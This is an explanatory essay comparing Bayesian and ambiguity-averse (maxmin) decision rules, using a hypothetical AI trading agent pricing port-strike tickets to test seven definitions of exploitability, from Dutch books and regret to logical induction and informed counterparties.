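# Are Ambiguity-Averse Agents More or Less Exploitable than Bayesian Agents?

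## How the two kinds of agent decide when probabilities are unknown

Many decisions depend on events whose probabilities nobody knows. Economists and philosophers call this ambiguity and distinguish it from risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin or a roulette wheel. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. Decision theory has two main ways of dealing with ambiguity. A Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each event and acts as if that probability were known. An ambiguity-averse agent, other things equal, prefers bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Theorists usually model such an agent as having a set of candidate probabilities and judging each option by whichever of them is worst for that option.

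Suppose an AI agent trades for its owner, and a stranger offers it a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a strike closes a certain port before the end of the month, and nothing otherwise. The agent has some news reports and a handful of past strikes to go on, but no reliable frequency. It must decide what to pay for the ticket, and what to charge if it issues one itself and owes the 100 dollars if the port closes. The stranger may know more about the port, may have picked this event for a reason, and may come back tomorrow with another offer. Theorists disagree about which kind of agent would lose more to such a stranger, and to follow the disagreement we need to know how each kind sets its prices.

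### One prior

A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might turn out. When it learns something, it conditions on the evidence by dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose it gives the strike a probability of 0.45, then reads that the dockers have called a ballot, which it thinks is twice as likely if a strike is coming as if none is. The weight on a strike becomes 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, against 0.55 on no strike, so the new probability is 0.90 / 1.45, or about 0.62.

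To choose, the agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is, and weights it by its probability. If an option f yields the outcome f(s) when the world is in state s, its value is

V(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

where P is the agent's current distribution and u its utility function. The agent takes the option with the highest V.

The best-known argument for deciding this way comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of appealing axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued earlier that a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

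Neither argument settles which distribution an agent should hold. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) illustrate this in their survey, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, with John, a 70-year-old smoker who enters his cholesterol and blood pressure into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. They return 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent. A Bayesian who weights them equally arrives at 36 per cent, but nothing in Savage's axioms favours equal weights, and a Bayesian who trusts only the fourth calculator satisfies them just as well. Gilboa and Marinacci think it can be more rational for John to admit that he does not know the probability than to act on a number he picked arbitrarily. A committed Bayesian would answer that John has to decide whether to buy extra insurance anyway, and that under the axioms he should decide as if he had a number.

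### Ellsberg's two urns

Some ordinary choices are inconsistent with any single probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described the best-known case. In the version in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, but the subject is told nothing about the mix in urn B. The subject can bet on either colour from either urn, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars. The typical subject does not care which colour to bet on, but prefers urn A to urn B for either colour.

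No prior produces these choices. Let q be the probability that the subject gives to drawing black from urn B. All four bets have the same prize, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers the bet that is likelier to win. Preferring black from A to black from B then requires 0.5 > q. Preferring red from A to red from B requires 0.5 > 1 − q, which means q > 0.5. These conditions contradict each other. The subject's attitude to risk cannot explain the choices either, because the utility of the prize cancels out of each comparison.

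Some of these subjects may have been careless, but Ellsberg was interested in people who stood by their choices after thinking them over. When he tested Savage, Savage made choices that broke his own axioms. In Ellsberg's account, such people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they don't actually expect the worst. A minority seek out the unknown urn instead, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

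A Bayesian can reply that the subject's information about urn B is symmetric between red and black, so q should be 0.5 and the urns are equally good. The subject could also toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back, which guarantees a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever urn B contains. Gilboa and Marinacci accept that this reasoning is tempting for urns, but deny that it carries over to most real decisions. "The port closes" and "the port stays open" are not symmetric in the way red and black are, so symmetry gives no reason to set the probability of a strike at 0.5. The agent is not completely ignorant about ports, but doesn't know enough to settle on a probability.

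Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, turn the urn pattern into a definition that does not depend on any theory of probability. An agent is ambiguity-averse about a pair of propositions if it would rather bet on the clear one than on the murky one, and would also rather bet against the clear one than against the murky one. They argue that such agents are vulnerable to money pumps, sequences of choices in which they give up something they could have kept for free. The definition does not specify what decision rule produces the pattern.

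### A set of priors and the maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the subject has too little information about urn B to form a prior, so he or she treats a whole set of distributions as possible and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. Their formula, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published in a journal in 1989, changes the Bayesian one in a single place:

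V(f) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

Here C is the set of priors. It contains its boundary and every weighted average of any two distributions in it. An agent that follows the rule computes each option's expected utility under every distribution in C and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is why the rule is called maxmin.

Suppose a subject thinks that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls. With utility measured in dollars, a bet on black from urn B is worth 40 in the worst case, when the urn holds 40 black balls. A bet on red is also worth 40 in the worst case, when the urn holds 60 black balls. Either bet on urn A is worth 50, so the subject prefers urn A for both colors, as subjects usually do. A set running from 45 to 55 black balls, or from 0 to 100, would lead to the same choices, so the choices show that a subject's set has some width but not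 how much.

The rule also follows from axioms, which show what the maxmin agent gives up relative to Savage's. Bayesian theory requires independence: if an agent prefers f to g, mixing each of them with any third option h, in the same proportion, must not change that preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is a constant, meaning it pays the same in every state of the world. They then add uncertainty aversion, which says that if the agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. The urn shows why someone might accept the weaker requirement. Black from B and red from B are each worth 40 to the subject above, but a fair coin toss between the two wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 50. The two bets hedge each other, while mixing either of them with a constant provides no hedge. Gilboa and Marinacci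 report that the set C shrinks to a single prior exactly when mixing two equally good options never helps, so the Bayesian agent is a special case of the maxmin agent.

Other rules can produce the same caution. In the smooth-ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), the agent also holds probabilities over the candidate distributions. It applies a concave function to the expected utility under each candidate before averaging, so unfavourable candidates count for more but don't determine the choice alone. Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. His agent prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every prior in the agent's set, and when neither option meets that test, the agent may keep what it has. Minimax regret is a different criterion, based on shortfalls from the best available option instead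 of expected utilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish it from their own.

### What each agent pays for the ticket

The Bayesian agent gives the port strike, event E, a probability of 0.45. The maxmin agent's set contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.6, a range about as wide as the spread of John's five calculators. The midpoint of that range is 0.45, so the two agents share a central estimate and differ only in how they handle uncertainty about it. We also assume that the stakes are small enough for utility to be proportional to money, and that neither owner has anything else at stake in the port.

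If the Bayesian agent buys the ticket at price b, its expected gain is 100 × 0.45 − b = 45 − b, so it buys at any price below 45. If it issues a ticket at price s, it receives s now and expects to pay out 45, so it sells at any price above 45. At exactly 45, it is indifferent to trading.

The maxmin agent compares each trade with doing nothing, which is worth 0 under every prior. Buying at b has an expected gain of 100p − b, where p is the probability of E. This is lowest at p = 0.3, so the agent values the trade at 30 − b and buys only below 30. Selling at s has an expected gain of s − 100p, which is lowest at p = 0.6, so the agent values the trade at s − 60 and sells only above 60. Between 30 and 60 it neither buys nor sells.

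The gap exists because the worst prior depends on which side of the trade the agent is on. A buyer of the ticket fears that the strike is unlikely, while an issuer fears that it is likely. Selling a ticket on E for 60 is the same as buying a ticket against E for 40, since in both cases the agent loses 40 if the port closes and gains 60 if it stays open. The maxmin agent values a ticket on E at 30 and a ticket against E at 40 when it considers them separately, but it values the pair at 100 because together they pay 100 for certain. A Bayesian agent's values for the two tickets, 45 and 55, add up to 100.

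The selling price of 60 applies to an agent that issues a new ticket. A maxmin agent that already owns one values it at 30 and will sell it for 31. If Bewley's agent treats holding the ticket as its status quo, it keeps the ticket until someone offers at least 60.

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, found the same gap for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. An uncertainty-averse investor neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short over a range of prices, whereas standard expected-utility theory predicts exactly one such price. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) confirms the result in a more general model and compares the range to a dealer's bid-ask spread. Ordinary risk aversion does not have this effect. A risk-averse Bayesian lowers its price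 for a large ticket, but the reduction becomes negligible as the ticket shrinks. The maxmin agent still buys a ticket that pays one dollar only below 30 cents and sells it only above 60.

### How wide the range is

The maxmin rule does not fix the range at 0.3 to 0.6. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the set of priors reflects both information and taste, so an agent with a narrow set may know a great deal, or may know little and not be much bothered by it. They also describe a model in which the agent acts on only some of the probabilities its information allows. The contents of the set therefore determine how far the rule deserves a common complaint, which they make themselves when they call its worst-case reasoning "almost paranoid".

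The designer of an artificial agent chooses how wide the range is. One simple method, which Gilboa and Marinacci mention, is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution. A distance of 0.15 around 0.45 gives the range used here, and a distance of zero makes the agent Bayesian.

| Probabilities the agent allows for E | Buys below | Sells above | Prices at which it stays out |
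|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 only (Bayesian) | 45 | 45 | 45 alone |
| 0.43 to 0.47 | 43 | 47 | 43 to 47 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 30 | 60 | 30 to 60 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 to 100 |

Every row below the Bayesian one describes an ambiguity-averse agent. An agent with a range of 0.43 to 0.47 accepts nearly every price that the Bayesian agent accepts, and an observer would need many offers close to 45 dollars to tell the two apart. An agent with a range of 0 to 1 never pays anything for the ticket and never issues one for less than 100 dollars.

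## What it means to exploit an agent

An agent that refuses to trade at nearly every price gives the stranger hardly any chance to take its money, but it also passes up a ticket on the strike at 1 dollar. Whether it is hard to exploit depends on what "exploit" means, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists use at least seven definitions. The definitions differ in the benchmark for the agent's result and in whose probabilities are used to measure it.

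### Losing whatever happens

Sure loss is the strictest definition. Suppose the agent accepts k trades, and Xⱼ(s) is its net gain from trade j if the world is in state s. The agent suffers a sure loss when

X₁(s) + X₂(s) + … + Xₖ(s) < 0 in every state s

An agent that pays 55 dollars for a ticket on the strike and 50 dollars for a ticket against it spends 105 dollars on a pair that returns exactly 100, so it loses 5 dollars whether or not the port closes. The stranger who sold it both tickets needed to know only the agent's prices and nothing about the port.

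The Dutch books that Ramsey and de Finetti described are sure losses of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, odds that obey the axioms of probability never allow one, at least when the number of bets is finite. Odds that break the axioms allow a set of bets that is certain to cost one side money, but that side need not be the agent. If the stranger had bought the two tickets at 55 and 50 instead of selling them, the agent would have collected 105 and paid out 100. Alan Hájek calls this sure gain for the agent with inconsistent prices a "Czech book". An agent with such prices therefore loses only if it meets a counterparty who spots the inconsistency and the agent then agrees to bet. Some versions of the argument address this by assuming that the agent must post prices and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses, but most traders can refuse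 a bet.

A dominated sequence of choices is a failure against a different benchmark, namely something else the agent could have done. Write σ(s) for the final outcome of a sequence of choices σ in state s. The sequence is dominated if another available sequence σ′ satisfies

u(σ′(s)) > u(σ(s)) in every state s

An agent that accepts 5 dollars from a stranger when it could have accepted 10 on the same terms gains in every state, so it does not suffer a sure loss, but its choice is dominated.

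In Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, an agent starts with an asset and can immediately pay a small penalty to keep a slightly worse version of it. If it declines, it will learn whether some event has happened and can then swap the asset for another. The agent foresees that it will swap whatever it learns, but it currently prefers not to, so it pays the penalty. It could have kept the original asset without penalty by declining every offer. This is a money pump even if nobody receives the penalty, because the agent only has to end up with something certainly worse. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that inferring irrationality from being pumpable faces many objections, which their proof does not answer.

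### Losing on average, and by whose probabilities

Sure loss and dominance involve no probabilities at all, which makes them easy to apply but leaves out most of the ways in which people lose money. The third definition is expected loss under the true probabilities. If P* is the true distribution and X(s) is the agent's total net gain from its trades in state s, the expected loss is

L = −Σₛ P*(s) · X(s)

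and the agent is exploited when L is positive. Suppose the port's owners have privately settled with the union, so that the chance of a strike is really 0.2, and the stranger knows it. The Bayesian agent, which still believes 0.45, buys a ticket at 44. Its expected loss is 44 − 20 = 24 dollars. It would gain 56 if the port closed after all, so it has not suffered a sure loss.

By the agent's own beliefs, the same purchase has an expected gain of 1 dollar. Neither a Bayesian agent nor a maxmin agent accepts a trade that it expects to lose on, so no single trade can exploit either agent by its own beliefs. Such an agent can fail only through inconsistency, either by accepting several trades that each look fair but together guarantee a loss, or by abandoning a plan that it still had reason to follow. Philosophers who want a test of rationality therefore favour sure loss and dominance, which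 an agent could in principle check for itself, but the agent's owner is more likely to care about L.

A third way to judge the purchase is by its outcome. If the port closes, the agent makes a 56-dollar profit on its 44-dollar ticket, so the purchase was good in hindsight even though the seller was cheating the agent. A single outcome is mostly luck, so hindsight is useful only over many rounds, as in the regret-based definitions below.

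It is also unclear what the "true" probability of a one-off strike is. It could be the frequency of strikes over many similar disputes, or the probability given everything the counterparty knows. The second reading fits the word "exploit" better, because a counterparty who knows of the settlement is using the agent's ignorance against it. An agent that loses to a counterparty as ignorant as itself was merely wrong.

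### Surplus taken by a designer

An agent can also do badly while ending no poorer than it began. A designer, meaning a counterparty that writes the rules of the interaction, may arrange things so that the agent gets almost nothing out of a deal that creates a great deal of value. Let b be the agent's way of behaving, m(b) the rules that serve the designer best against an agent that behaves that way, and U the agent's expected payoff. The agent's shortfall is

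T = U(b₀, m(b₀)) − U(b, m(b))

where b₀ is another way of behaving that the agent could have adopted. The designer has taken this surplus to the extent that its own payoff is higher with b than with b₀.

A seller deals every day with the same buyer. The item costs the seller nothing and is worth 100 dollars to the buyer on half of the days and 60 on the others, but the seller cannot tell which kind of day it is. If the buyer buys whenever the price is no higher than the item's value, the seller does best to charge 60, which brings in 60 a day. A price of 100 would sell only half the time and bring in 50 a day. The buyer therefore keeps 40 dollars on the good days, or 20 a day on average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a result by Braverman and colleagues in which the buyer uses a common kind of learning algorithm that mostly repeats whatever has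 earned the most so far. The seller can then take the full surplus, which here is 80 dollars a day. The buyer is left with about nothing from trading, and T is 20.

The size of T depends on the choice of b₀. If b₀ is refusing to deal, T is positive only when the agent ends up poorer than if it had not dealt. If b₀ is a credible refusal to pay more than 10 dollars, the seller does best to charge 10, and the buyer keeps 70 a day on average. Compared with that, even the sensible buyer who keeps 20 gives up 50. Anyone who claims that a designer exploits an agent has to say what the agent could have secured instead, and that is often the most contestable part of the claim.

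### An opponent who knows the agent's strategy

Game theorists have a benchmark that needs no such choice, but only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value v*, the average payoff that a player's best strategy guarantees against any opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall of a strategy π as

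δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where b(π) is the best response to π, the reply that leaves the agent with the least. Exploitability is the average of δ over the two seats. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0. A player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses 0.25 a round on average to an opponent who always picks paper, so its δ is 0.25. Picking each option a third of the time gives a δ of 0.

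An agent can lose far more to its best response than to a strong opponent. Timbers and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and it lost 0.72 units a game to a program close to optimal play. The exact best response would have won about 2.39 units a game from it, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would win from a player choosing moves at random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly justifies computing the worst case exactly on the grounds that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have learned to exploit those particular opponents.

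In large games nobody can compute the best response, so researchers train an opponent to approximate it. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues did this in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) for Solly, their agent for a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game played with hidden digits. Solly won 60 per cent of 1,000 two-player hands against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 55 per cent against its o3 model. Against an opponent trained only to beat one frozen copy of Solly, it won 44 per cent and lost 12 dollars per 100 hands. That loss is a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more.

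The worst-case definition carries over poorly to trade. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who maximises its own payoff also minimises the agent's. In a negotiation, the counterparty usually earns nothing by ruining the agent and may earn more by leaving it something, so a worst case that assumes a spiteful counterparty overstates the harm a greedy one would do. With three or more players, as Dewey and colleagues point out, even equilibrium play loses its worst-case guarantee.

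### Regret over many rounds

Regret is the comparison in hindsight, spread over n rounds. Let uₐ(i) be the payoff that action a would have earned in round i, and let aᵢ be the action the agent actually took. External regret per round is

R = (1/n) · [maxₐ Σᵢ uₐ(i) − Σᵢ u_{aᵢ}(i)]

which is the agent's shortfall from the best single action, repeated throughout. Swap regret allows a finer comparison. Let f be any rule that replaces each action with another, such as "whenever you stayed out, buy instead". Then

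R_swap = (1/n) · max_f Σᵢ [u_{f(aᵢ)}(i) − u_{aᵢ}(i)]

An agent can have no external regret and still have swap regret. Suppose that every month for ten months the stranger will trade either way at 45 dollars on a ticket that pays 100 if a strike closes the port that month. In five of the months, the agent issues a ticket and the port stays open, so it earns 5 × 45 = 225 dollars. In the other five it stays out, and the port closes in three of them. Always issuing would have earned 225 − 75 = 150 dollars, always buying would have lost 150, and always staying out would have earned nothing. The agent earned more than any of these, so it has no external regret. But if it had bought whenever it stayed out, it would have earned another 3 × 55 − 2 × 45 = 75 dollars, so its swap regret is 7.50 dollars a month.

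Neither formula includes an opponent. Deng, Schneider and Sivan made the connection to exploitation in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), which studies how much an opponent can earn against a learner. They compare this with the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy when the other side responds optimally. Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can beat that value by an amount that does not shrink as the rounds go on. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), an algorithm with no external regret avoids manipulation only if it also has no swap regret. Swap regret therefore suggests that an opponent might profit by changing strategy over time. Even against a learner with no swap regret, an opponent can earn the Stackelberg value, which may leave the learner with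 a poor result.

Both kinds of regret also hold the payoffs of past rounds fixed, but the stranger might have raised the price if the agent had bought every month. An agent with zero regret might therefore still have gotten a better deal by behaving differently from the start.

### Unlimited gains at limited risk

The last definition comes from work on reasoning about mathematics, where an agent may know all the axioms and still be unsure whether a statement follows from them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, and the agent must buy and sell shares at its listed prices every day. Meanwhile, a separate process publishes more and more proved statements. On each day, a trader's plausible net worths are the values that its holdings could have, given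 what has been proved by then. If Tᵢ is the set of trades made on day i, Dₙ the statements proved by day n, and W(·) the value of the holdings in a possible world W, the trader exploits the agent when the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a floor but no ceiling. The logical-induction criterion is that no trader exploits the agent in this sense if its strategy is efficiently computable, which means that its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of the day.

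Their example is an agent that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears on day t, the trader's worst plausible net worth falls by 50 cents a day, so the trader never risks more than t × 50 cents. From then on, every share it buys for 50 cents is certainly worth a dollar, and its profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that are never settled individually. If it holds ten shares in each of two statements, bought for 5 dollars in total, and a proof shows that at least one of the two is true, the holding is worth at least 10 dollars even if nobody ever learns which one.

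Garrabrant and colleagues call their criterion a weakening of the "no Dutch book" condition. An agent that meets it may still lose a very large sum, as long as the losses eventually stop. A trader with enough computing power to find patterns that efficient traders miss could also keep winning against it. The researchers prove that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, but its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

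### Four cases

The stranger who knows of the secret settlement sells the Bayesian agent a new 44-dollar ticket every month, each with a true probability of 0.2. The agent loses 24 dollars a month on average, although it suffers no sure loss and no single purchase is dominated. Over many months, its average regret at having bought the tickets also approaches 24 dollars a month. If the agent never lowers its estimate, a stranger who sets aside a fixed sum and stakes a small share of it each time can expect winnings that grow without limit, which is close to what the logical-induction criterion forbids.

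In the second case the stranger steers the agent. The stranger has a ticket on the port and one on a rail strike, each with a true probability of 0.4, and wants to get rid of the port ticket. A maxmin agent whose lowest probability is 0.3 for each event may buy one of them. The stranger asks 29 dollars for the rail ticket and 25 for the port ticket, and the agent buys the port ticket, as the stranger intended. Under the true probabilities, the agent's expected gain is 15 dollars, compared with 11 for the rail ticket. The stranger has influenced the agent without exploiting it. Something similar can happen with learning algorithms. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) cites contract settings in which both sides do better when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. Manipulability in Hartline's sense concerns how much the opponent gains, and that gain need not reduce the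 learner's payoff.

An agent can also miss a gain without being exploited. Suppose a shipping firm short of cash offers a port ticket for 35 dollars when the true probability is 0.45. The Bayesian agent buys it and gains 10 dollars on average. The maxmin agent with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 declines, since 35 is above its limit of 30. Its expected loss is zero, and declining is not dominated, because a buyer would have lost 35 dollars if the port stayed open. The maxmin agent's owner is 10 dollars worse off on average than if the agent had bought the ticket, but the firm is worse off too, since it would rather have sold, so nobody has collected the missing gain. If the counterparty had caused the refusal on purpose and profited from it, for example by making the terms so vague that a friend could buy the ticket cheaply, this would be exploitation through the agent's caution.

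The last case is an agent that refuses every trade. It can never suffer a sure loss, and its expected loss is always zero. But suppose the stranger offers a ticket on the strike for 40 dollars and a ticket against it for 50. Buying both costs 90 and returns 100 for certain, so refusing both is dominated. The agent also has regret of 10 dollars a round if the shipping firm keeps repeating its offer. In the daily sale, its shortfall T against the ordinary buyer is 20, but the seller earns nothing from the agent.

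An agent that refuses every bet is safe only if it can stay out for free. Timbers and colleagues calculate that in two-player hold'em poker, a player who always folds has a δ of 1.50 big blinds summed over the two seats, because the rules force each player to put money in before seeing any cards and the folder loses it every time. A player who always calls scores 2.33, and one who chooses at random scores 8.80, so always folding is a poor strategy but far from the worst. In chess, resigning every game gives the maximum possible exploitability. A strong player who always loses to one clever line of play gets the same score, which Timbers and colleagues treat as a defect of the measure. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. The logical-induction criterion doesn't apply to an agent that may refuse, because in that set-up the agent must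 trade at its listed prices.

A counterparty needs very different knowledge to exploit an agent in each of the seven senses.

| Definition | Benchmark | What the counterparty must know |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | Not trading, in every state | The agent's prices; nothing about the events |
| Dominated sequence of choices | Another sequence open to the agent, in every state | What the agent will choose at each step, including after news |
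| Expected loss under the true probabilities | Not trading, on average | Something about the events that the agent's price does not reflect |
| Surplus taken by a designer | What the agent would have kept by behaving in a named other way | How the agent responds to different rules |
| Exploitability in a zero-sum game | The value of the game | The agent's whole strategy, including how it randomises, but not its hidden cards |
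| External and swap regret | The best fixed action, or the best replacement for each action, in hindsight | Nothing for regret to arise; to profit from it, how the agent learns from past payoffs |
| Logical-induction criterion | A limit on every efficient trader's winnings | The agent's past and present prices, and a pattern that an efficient computation can find |

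## Trading with someone who knows more

A stranger who sells strike tickets makes money on average only if they know something that the agent's price doesn't reflect. The best argument for caution is that a maxmin agent has a protection against such a stranger that a Bayesian agent lacks. If its set of priors contains the true distribution and it starts with nothing at stake, a maxmin agent never accepts a trade that loses money on average.

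### The guarantee

Let X(s) be the agent's net gain from a trade if the world is in state s, C its set of priors and P* the true distribution. Declining is worth 0 under every prior, so the maxmin agent accepts only if

min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · X(s) ≥ 0

Suppose that P* belongs to C. The lowest of several numbers cannot exceed any of them, so

Σₛ P*(s) · X(s) ≥ min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · X(s) ≥ 0

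and the trade's true expected value is not negative. The agent does not need to know which member of its set is the true one. The counterparty may know P* and the agent's whole set, and may choose the terms with both in mind.

The proof also works for a risk-averse agent whose wealth W is not random. Such an agent accepts X only if the expected value of u(W + X) is at least u(W) under every prior, including P*. Because u is concave, the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities (Jensen's inequality). So if the agent accepts X, u(W + the true mean of X) is at least u(W), and the true mean of X cannot be negative.

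The Bayesian agent gives the strike a probability of 0.45, and the maxmin agent's range is 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the stranger knows that the true probability is 0.35 and offers to sell a ticket for 44 dollars. The Bayesian agent buys it and loses 44 − 35 = 9 dollars on average. The maxmin agent values the purchase at 30 − 44 = −14 dollars and refuses. If the true probability were 0.55, the stranger would instead buy a ticket from the Bayesian agent for 46 dollars, and the agent would again lose 9 on average. The maxmin agent wouldn't sell a ticket for less than 60. If the true probability is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the maxmin agent loses nothing on average, while the Bayesian agent can lose up to about 14 dollars per ticket.

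The agent must already have a stake in the outcome. A maxmin agent that owns a ticket will sell it for 31 dollars, because that is more than the worst case of keeping it, which is 30 at a probability of 0.3. But the sale loses money on average at every probability above 0.31. If the true probability is 0.5, which is inside the agent's range, the average loss is 19 dollars. Similarly, an agent whose owner will lose 100 dollars if the port closes will pay up to 60 for a ticket that cancels the loss. At a true probability of 0.35, a price of 59 is 24 more than the ticket pays on average, though the owner gets certainty in exchange.

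The agent still has some protection over a series of trades. No trade it accepts lowers the worst-case value of everything it holds. If it began with a riskless sum and its set of priors has not changed, its total gain has a non-negative expected value under every prior in the set. An agent that paid 25 dollars for the ticket and sold it for 31 has made 6 dollars, though keeping the ticket would have earned more on average. Bewley's agent has stronger protection because it trades only when the new position is better than the old one under every prior. If its set contains the true probabilities, none of its trades loses money on average, whatever it held before.

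### When the truth is outside the set

Now suppose the true probability is 0.2. The stranger asks 29 dollars, and the maxmin agent buys because its worst-case gain is 1 dollar. It loses 29 − 20 = 9 dollars on average. The Bayesian agent lost the same amount at a true probability of 0.35, when the stranger asked a higher price.

The loss cannot be arbitrarily large. Call the distance between two distributions the biggest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. If the true distribution is at distance d from the nearest member of the set, then for any accepted trade

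expected loss ≤ d · (largest possible gain − smallest possible gain)

The net result of buying a ticket differs by 100 dollars between the two outcomes. A true probability of 0.2 is 0.1 away from the maxmin agent's set, so the agent's expected loss is at most 10 dollars. The same bound applies to a Bayesian agent, whose set contains one distribution. That distribution is 0.25 away from the truth, so the agent's expected loss is at most 25 dollars, and at a price of 44 dollars it is 24. The maxmin agent's limit is 15 dollars lower on each ticket it buys, but the agent has no special protection against a truth that its designer did not foresee.

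### The offer is part of the evidence

A designer would probably build the range from records of past disputes, which show how often disputes like this one close a port. But the guarantee requires the probability that the port closes given that this stranger has offered this ticket at this price.

Suppose that 45 per cent of such disputes close the port, and that the stranger learns each month's outcome in advance. The stranger offers a ticket at 29 dollars only in months when the port will stay open. The agent's records are accurate, and the true frequency lies in the middle of its range, yet every ticket it buys is worthless. It loses 29 dollars in 55 months out of 100, or about 16 dollars a month. A Bayesian agent that pays 44 dollars a ticket loses about 24 a month. Whenever the stranger makes an offer, the true probability of a strike is zero, but no range built from background odds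 includes zero for an event that happens in almost half of all disputes. If the agent extended its range down to zero, it would never pay anything for a ticket.

Most sellers know less than this. Let p be the background probability, and suppose that a share λ of sellers know the outcome and offer tickets only when the port will stay open, while the others need cash and sell in any case. An agent then receives offers in a fraction 1 − λp of all cases, and the port closes after an offer in a fraction p(1 − λ). So

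P(port closes | offer) = p(1 − λ) / (1 − λp)

When p is 0.45, a Bayesian agent that pays 44 begins to lose money on average once 4 per cent of sellers know the outcome. A maxmin agent that pays 29 begins to lose only when half of them do. When p is 0.35, the Bayesian agent loses even if no seller knows the outcome, and the maxmin agent begins to lose when about 24 per cent do. The width of its range therefore lets the maxmin agent trade with a larger share of informed sellers before it loses money on average.

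This calculation is too favorable to the maxmin agent because it assumes that sellers short of cash will accept 29 dollars as readily as 44. An honest seller who thinks the ticket is worth 45 has little reason to sell it for 29, while a seller who knows it is worthless will gladly do so. The maxmin agent buys only at prices that drive honest sellers away, so a larger share of its sellers may be informed.

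Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that in economic life somebody who knows more than we do usually stands to gain from our decisions. He suggests that ambiguity aversion may be a sensible rule of thumb for dealing with such people, which we also apply where it isn't needed, as in Ellsberg's urn experiments. There the subject may bet on either colour from either urn, so the offer reveals nothing about what the experimenter knows, and avoiding the unknown urn gives no protection. A Bayesian agent with a single prior can be just as wary if it treats an offer as evidence of what the other party knows.

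If a maxmin agent has recorded how often the tickets strangers offered it in the past paid out, it can restore its guarantee by building its set of probabilities from that frequency instead, with a margin around it. This works only as long as the same kinds of strangers keep coming. Once the agent has learned to trust sellers asking 29 dollars, it attracts sellers with worse tickets at that price.

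In some models, a trader in this position does best not to trade at all. *The asymmetrical Acquisition of information about the range of asset value* (2025) describes a market in which uninformed traders do not know the range within which an asset's value lies. An uninformed trader who follows the maxmin rule worries that the lower limit may be very close to the price when buying, and that the upper limit may be when selling short, so this trader's best volume is zero. Caution helps less if the trader keeps quoting prices. In *Information-Based Trading* (2022), two traders quote bid and offer prices, and one has better information. The better-informed trader comes out ahead even when the other can adapt its spread and its risk aversion.

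### Models that are wrong about the process

The range can also fail without any selection of offers, because the agent has misunderstood how strikes come about. Suppose it assumes that the probability of a strike is unknown but the same every month, when it is actually 0.15 in even months and 0.75 in odd ones, an average of 0.45. A stranger who knows the pattern sells tickets to the agent in even months and buys them from it in odd months.

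The Bayesian agent buys at 44 in the even months and issues at 46 in the odd ones, losing an average of 29 dollars per trade. The maxmin agent buys at 29 and issues at 61, so its caution roughly halves the average loss, to 14 dollars. But it may lose this protection as it gathers data. As it watches for longer, the share of months with port closures settles near 45 per cent. If it drops the candidate probabilities that this record makes unlikely, its range narrows towards 0.45 and it ends up trading at the Bayesian agent's prices. The data are accurate, but the agent's model is misspecified because it gives no weight to the process that produces them. Either agent could learn to avoid these losses if it treated a monthly cycle as possible from the start.

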